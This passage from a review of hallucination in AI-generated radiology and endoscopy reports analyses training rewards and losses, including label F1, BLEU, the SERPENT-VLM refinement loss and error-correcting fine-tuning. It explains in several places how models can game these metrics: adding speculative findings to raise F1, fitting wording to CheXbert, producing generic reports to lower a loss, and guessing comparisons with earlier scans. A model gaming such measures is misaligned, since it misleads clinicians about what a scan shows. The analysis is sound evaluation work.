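| | Label F1 | 0.363 | 0.282 | 49 |
| | Both | 0.394 | 0.436 | 67 |

Precision improved in every study, so a smaller share of the reported findings was wrong. But in Lu and colleagues' study, the clinical reward made the model report so many more findings that the number of unsupported ones rose by about a third. Guo and colleagues' model reported about a tenth fewer unsupported findings with the BLEU-4 reward.

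The estimates are rough because some papers average precision and recall over reports instead of pooling all the findings. An unsupported finding may also be real but missing from the radiologist's report. Reporting extra findings can also be worthwhile, because the model may miss fewer real ones. Lu and colleagues' original model missed 61% of the findings in the references, while the version trained on label F1 missed 38%.

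This is the expected effect of an F1 reward. As with the Object Consistency Score, adding a finding raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. For a report with an F1 of 0.5, mentioning a disease raises the expected score even if the disease has only a 26% chance of being in the reference. Lu and colleagues' method may add to this tendency because it gives extra weight to the words that most affect CheXbert's detection of diseases in the reference, so words for a disease that isn't in the reference may get less weight.

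Their results also show that label F1 can miss differences in report quality. Two of their models, one trained on all the data and the other on a selected fifth, both had a label F1 of 0.516. On GREEN, which matches radiologists' judgments more closely, they scored 0.311 and 0.258 respectively. EKAGen, an earlier model, had a lower label F1 than both (0.397) but a higher GREEN score (0.282) than the model trained on a fifth of the data. The training reward and the label F1 were both computed with CheXbert, so a higher label F1 may partly reflect wording that suits CheXbert.

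### SERPENT-VLM

SERPENT-VLM ties the report to the scan with an extra loss instead of a reward. Kapadnis, Patnaik and colleagues (2024), in *SERPENT-VLM*, summarise the image in one vector *e* and the generated report in another, *h*, then add the term

$$L_{\text{refine}}=\text{mean}\left(e^{-h\cdot e}\right)$$

The loss is lower when the two vectors point in a similar direction. Unlike BLEU, it has a useful gradient, because the report vector is built from the model's word probabilities. The best version weighted this loss at 0.7 and the cross-entropy loss at 0.3.

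Kapadnis and colleagues claim that their method produces reports free of hallucinations, but they measured only BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. On IU X-Ray, a collection of about 4,000 reports, the extra loss raised BLEU-4 from 0.157 to 0.190. Their evidence about invented content is a figure that highlights errors in other models' reports.

It is unclear why this loss would remove a false finding. Deleting a "no" may barely change the single vector that represents a whole report, as with CLIPScore. The loss also never compares a scan with the wrong report, so a model could lower it by making every report's vector resemble that of a typical chest X-ray, or by making the vectors longer.

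They also added noise to the images and took the model's higher scores as a sign of less hallucination. But noise would not affect a model that ignored the image and wrote a typical report every time.

The scores need independent confirmation. When Kapadnis and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight, all six metrics on IU X-Ray were 10% lower than in the best version. With the extra loss alone, all six were 24% lower. Metrics as different as BLEU-4 and BERTScore would not normally change by the same percentage. A BLEU-4 of 0.144 is also surprisingly high for a model trained without the reference reports.

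### Training a model to find and correct errors

In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 1,816 endoscopy images of the digestive tract. Specialists then marked and corrected each sentence that contained an error. Only 30% of the descriptions were entirely correct.

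Khanal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models in two ways. Standard fine-tuning trained the model to write the corrected report. Hallucination-aware fine-tuning trained it to label the sentences of GPT-4o's description as correct or hallucinated and then rewrite the hallucinated ones. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.6 7B. The third column is the share of 12 diagnostic questions, such as whether there is bleeding, that ChatGPT judged the report to answer correctly.

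| Report by | BLEU | Correct answers | Expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 86.0% | – |
| LLaVA, standard fine-tuning | 0.35 | 83.1% | 3.24 |
| LLaVA, hallucination-aware | 0.82 | 90.9% | 3.36 |

The jump in BLEU suggests that the hallucination-aware model edits GPT-4o's draft at test time, while the standard model writes from the image alone. The references are corrected drafts, so copying most of a draft would give a high BLEU score. If the model does edit the draft, the fairer comparison is between its output and that draft, where wrong answers fell from 14.0% to 9.1%. That would be a useful result for a correction tool, but it would not show that the model hallucinates less when it writes a report itself.

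The other three models also answered more questions correctly, with gains of 5 to 7 points over standard fine-tuning, though wrong answers include omissions as well as inventions. One expert rated 30 reports per model, and the ratings for the two versions differed by only 0.12 points. Repeated ratings of the same report typically varied by more than that, about 11%, or nearly 0.4 points.

The annotations are also useful for testing detectors. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal et al., 2026) presents such a test, built from the same images.

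### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Models learn some hallucinations from the reference reports. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one and write that an effusion is "unchanged" or that a pacemaker is "again seen". A model that receives only the current scan has no basis for these comparisons, but cross-entropy loss trains it to use the same words. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the reference describes parts of the chest as "unchanged". The baseline model, which lacks KERM's retrieved sentences and rewards, wrote that a pacemaker was "again seen", and KERM's report also contained the word "unchanged". Zhao and colleagues highlighted other errors in the baseline's report, such as its mention of an enlarged heart.

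Rewarding similarity to the reference report encourages models to guess about changes since an earlier scan. If the reference is "The pleural effusion is unchanged", a model that guesses the whole sentence gets a BLEU-2 score of 1, while "There is a pleural effusion", which includes everything the scan can show, gets 0.39. Rewarding label agreement doesn't discourage guessing, because it scores both sentences the same.

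In ReXVal, radiologists count comparisons with earlier exams that appear in the generated report but not in the reference, and separately count those that appear only in the reference. If both reports say "unchanged", the comparison counts as correct even when the model had no basis for it.

More context helps only if it includes the earlier findings. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) follows the rules of the ReXrank leaderboard, under which the model receives the reason for the examination and the note on earlier scans, but only one current image. The note can indicate that an earlier scan exists, but the model would need that scan or its report to determine whether an effusion has changed. Without either, developers would have to remove the comparisons from the reference texts before training.
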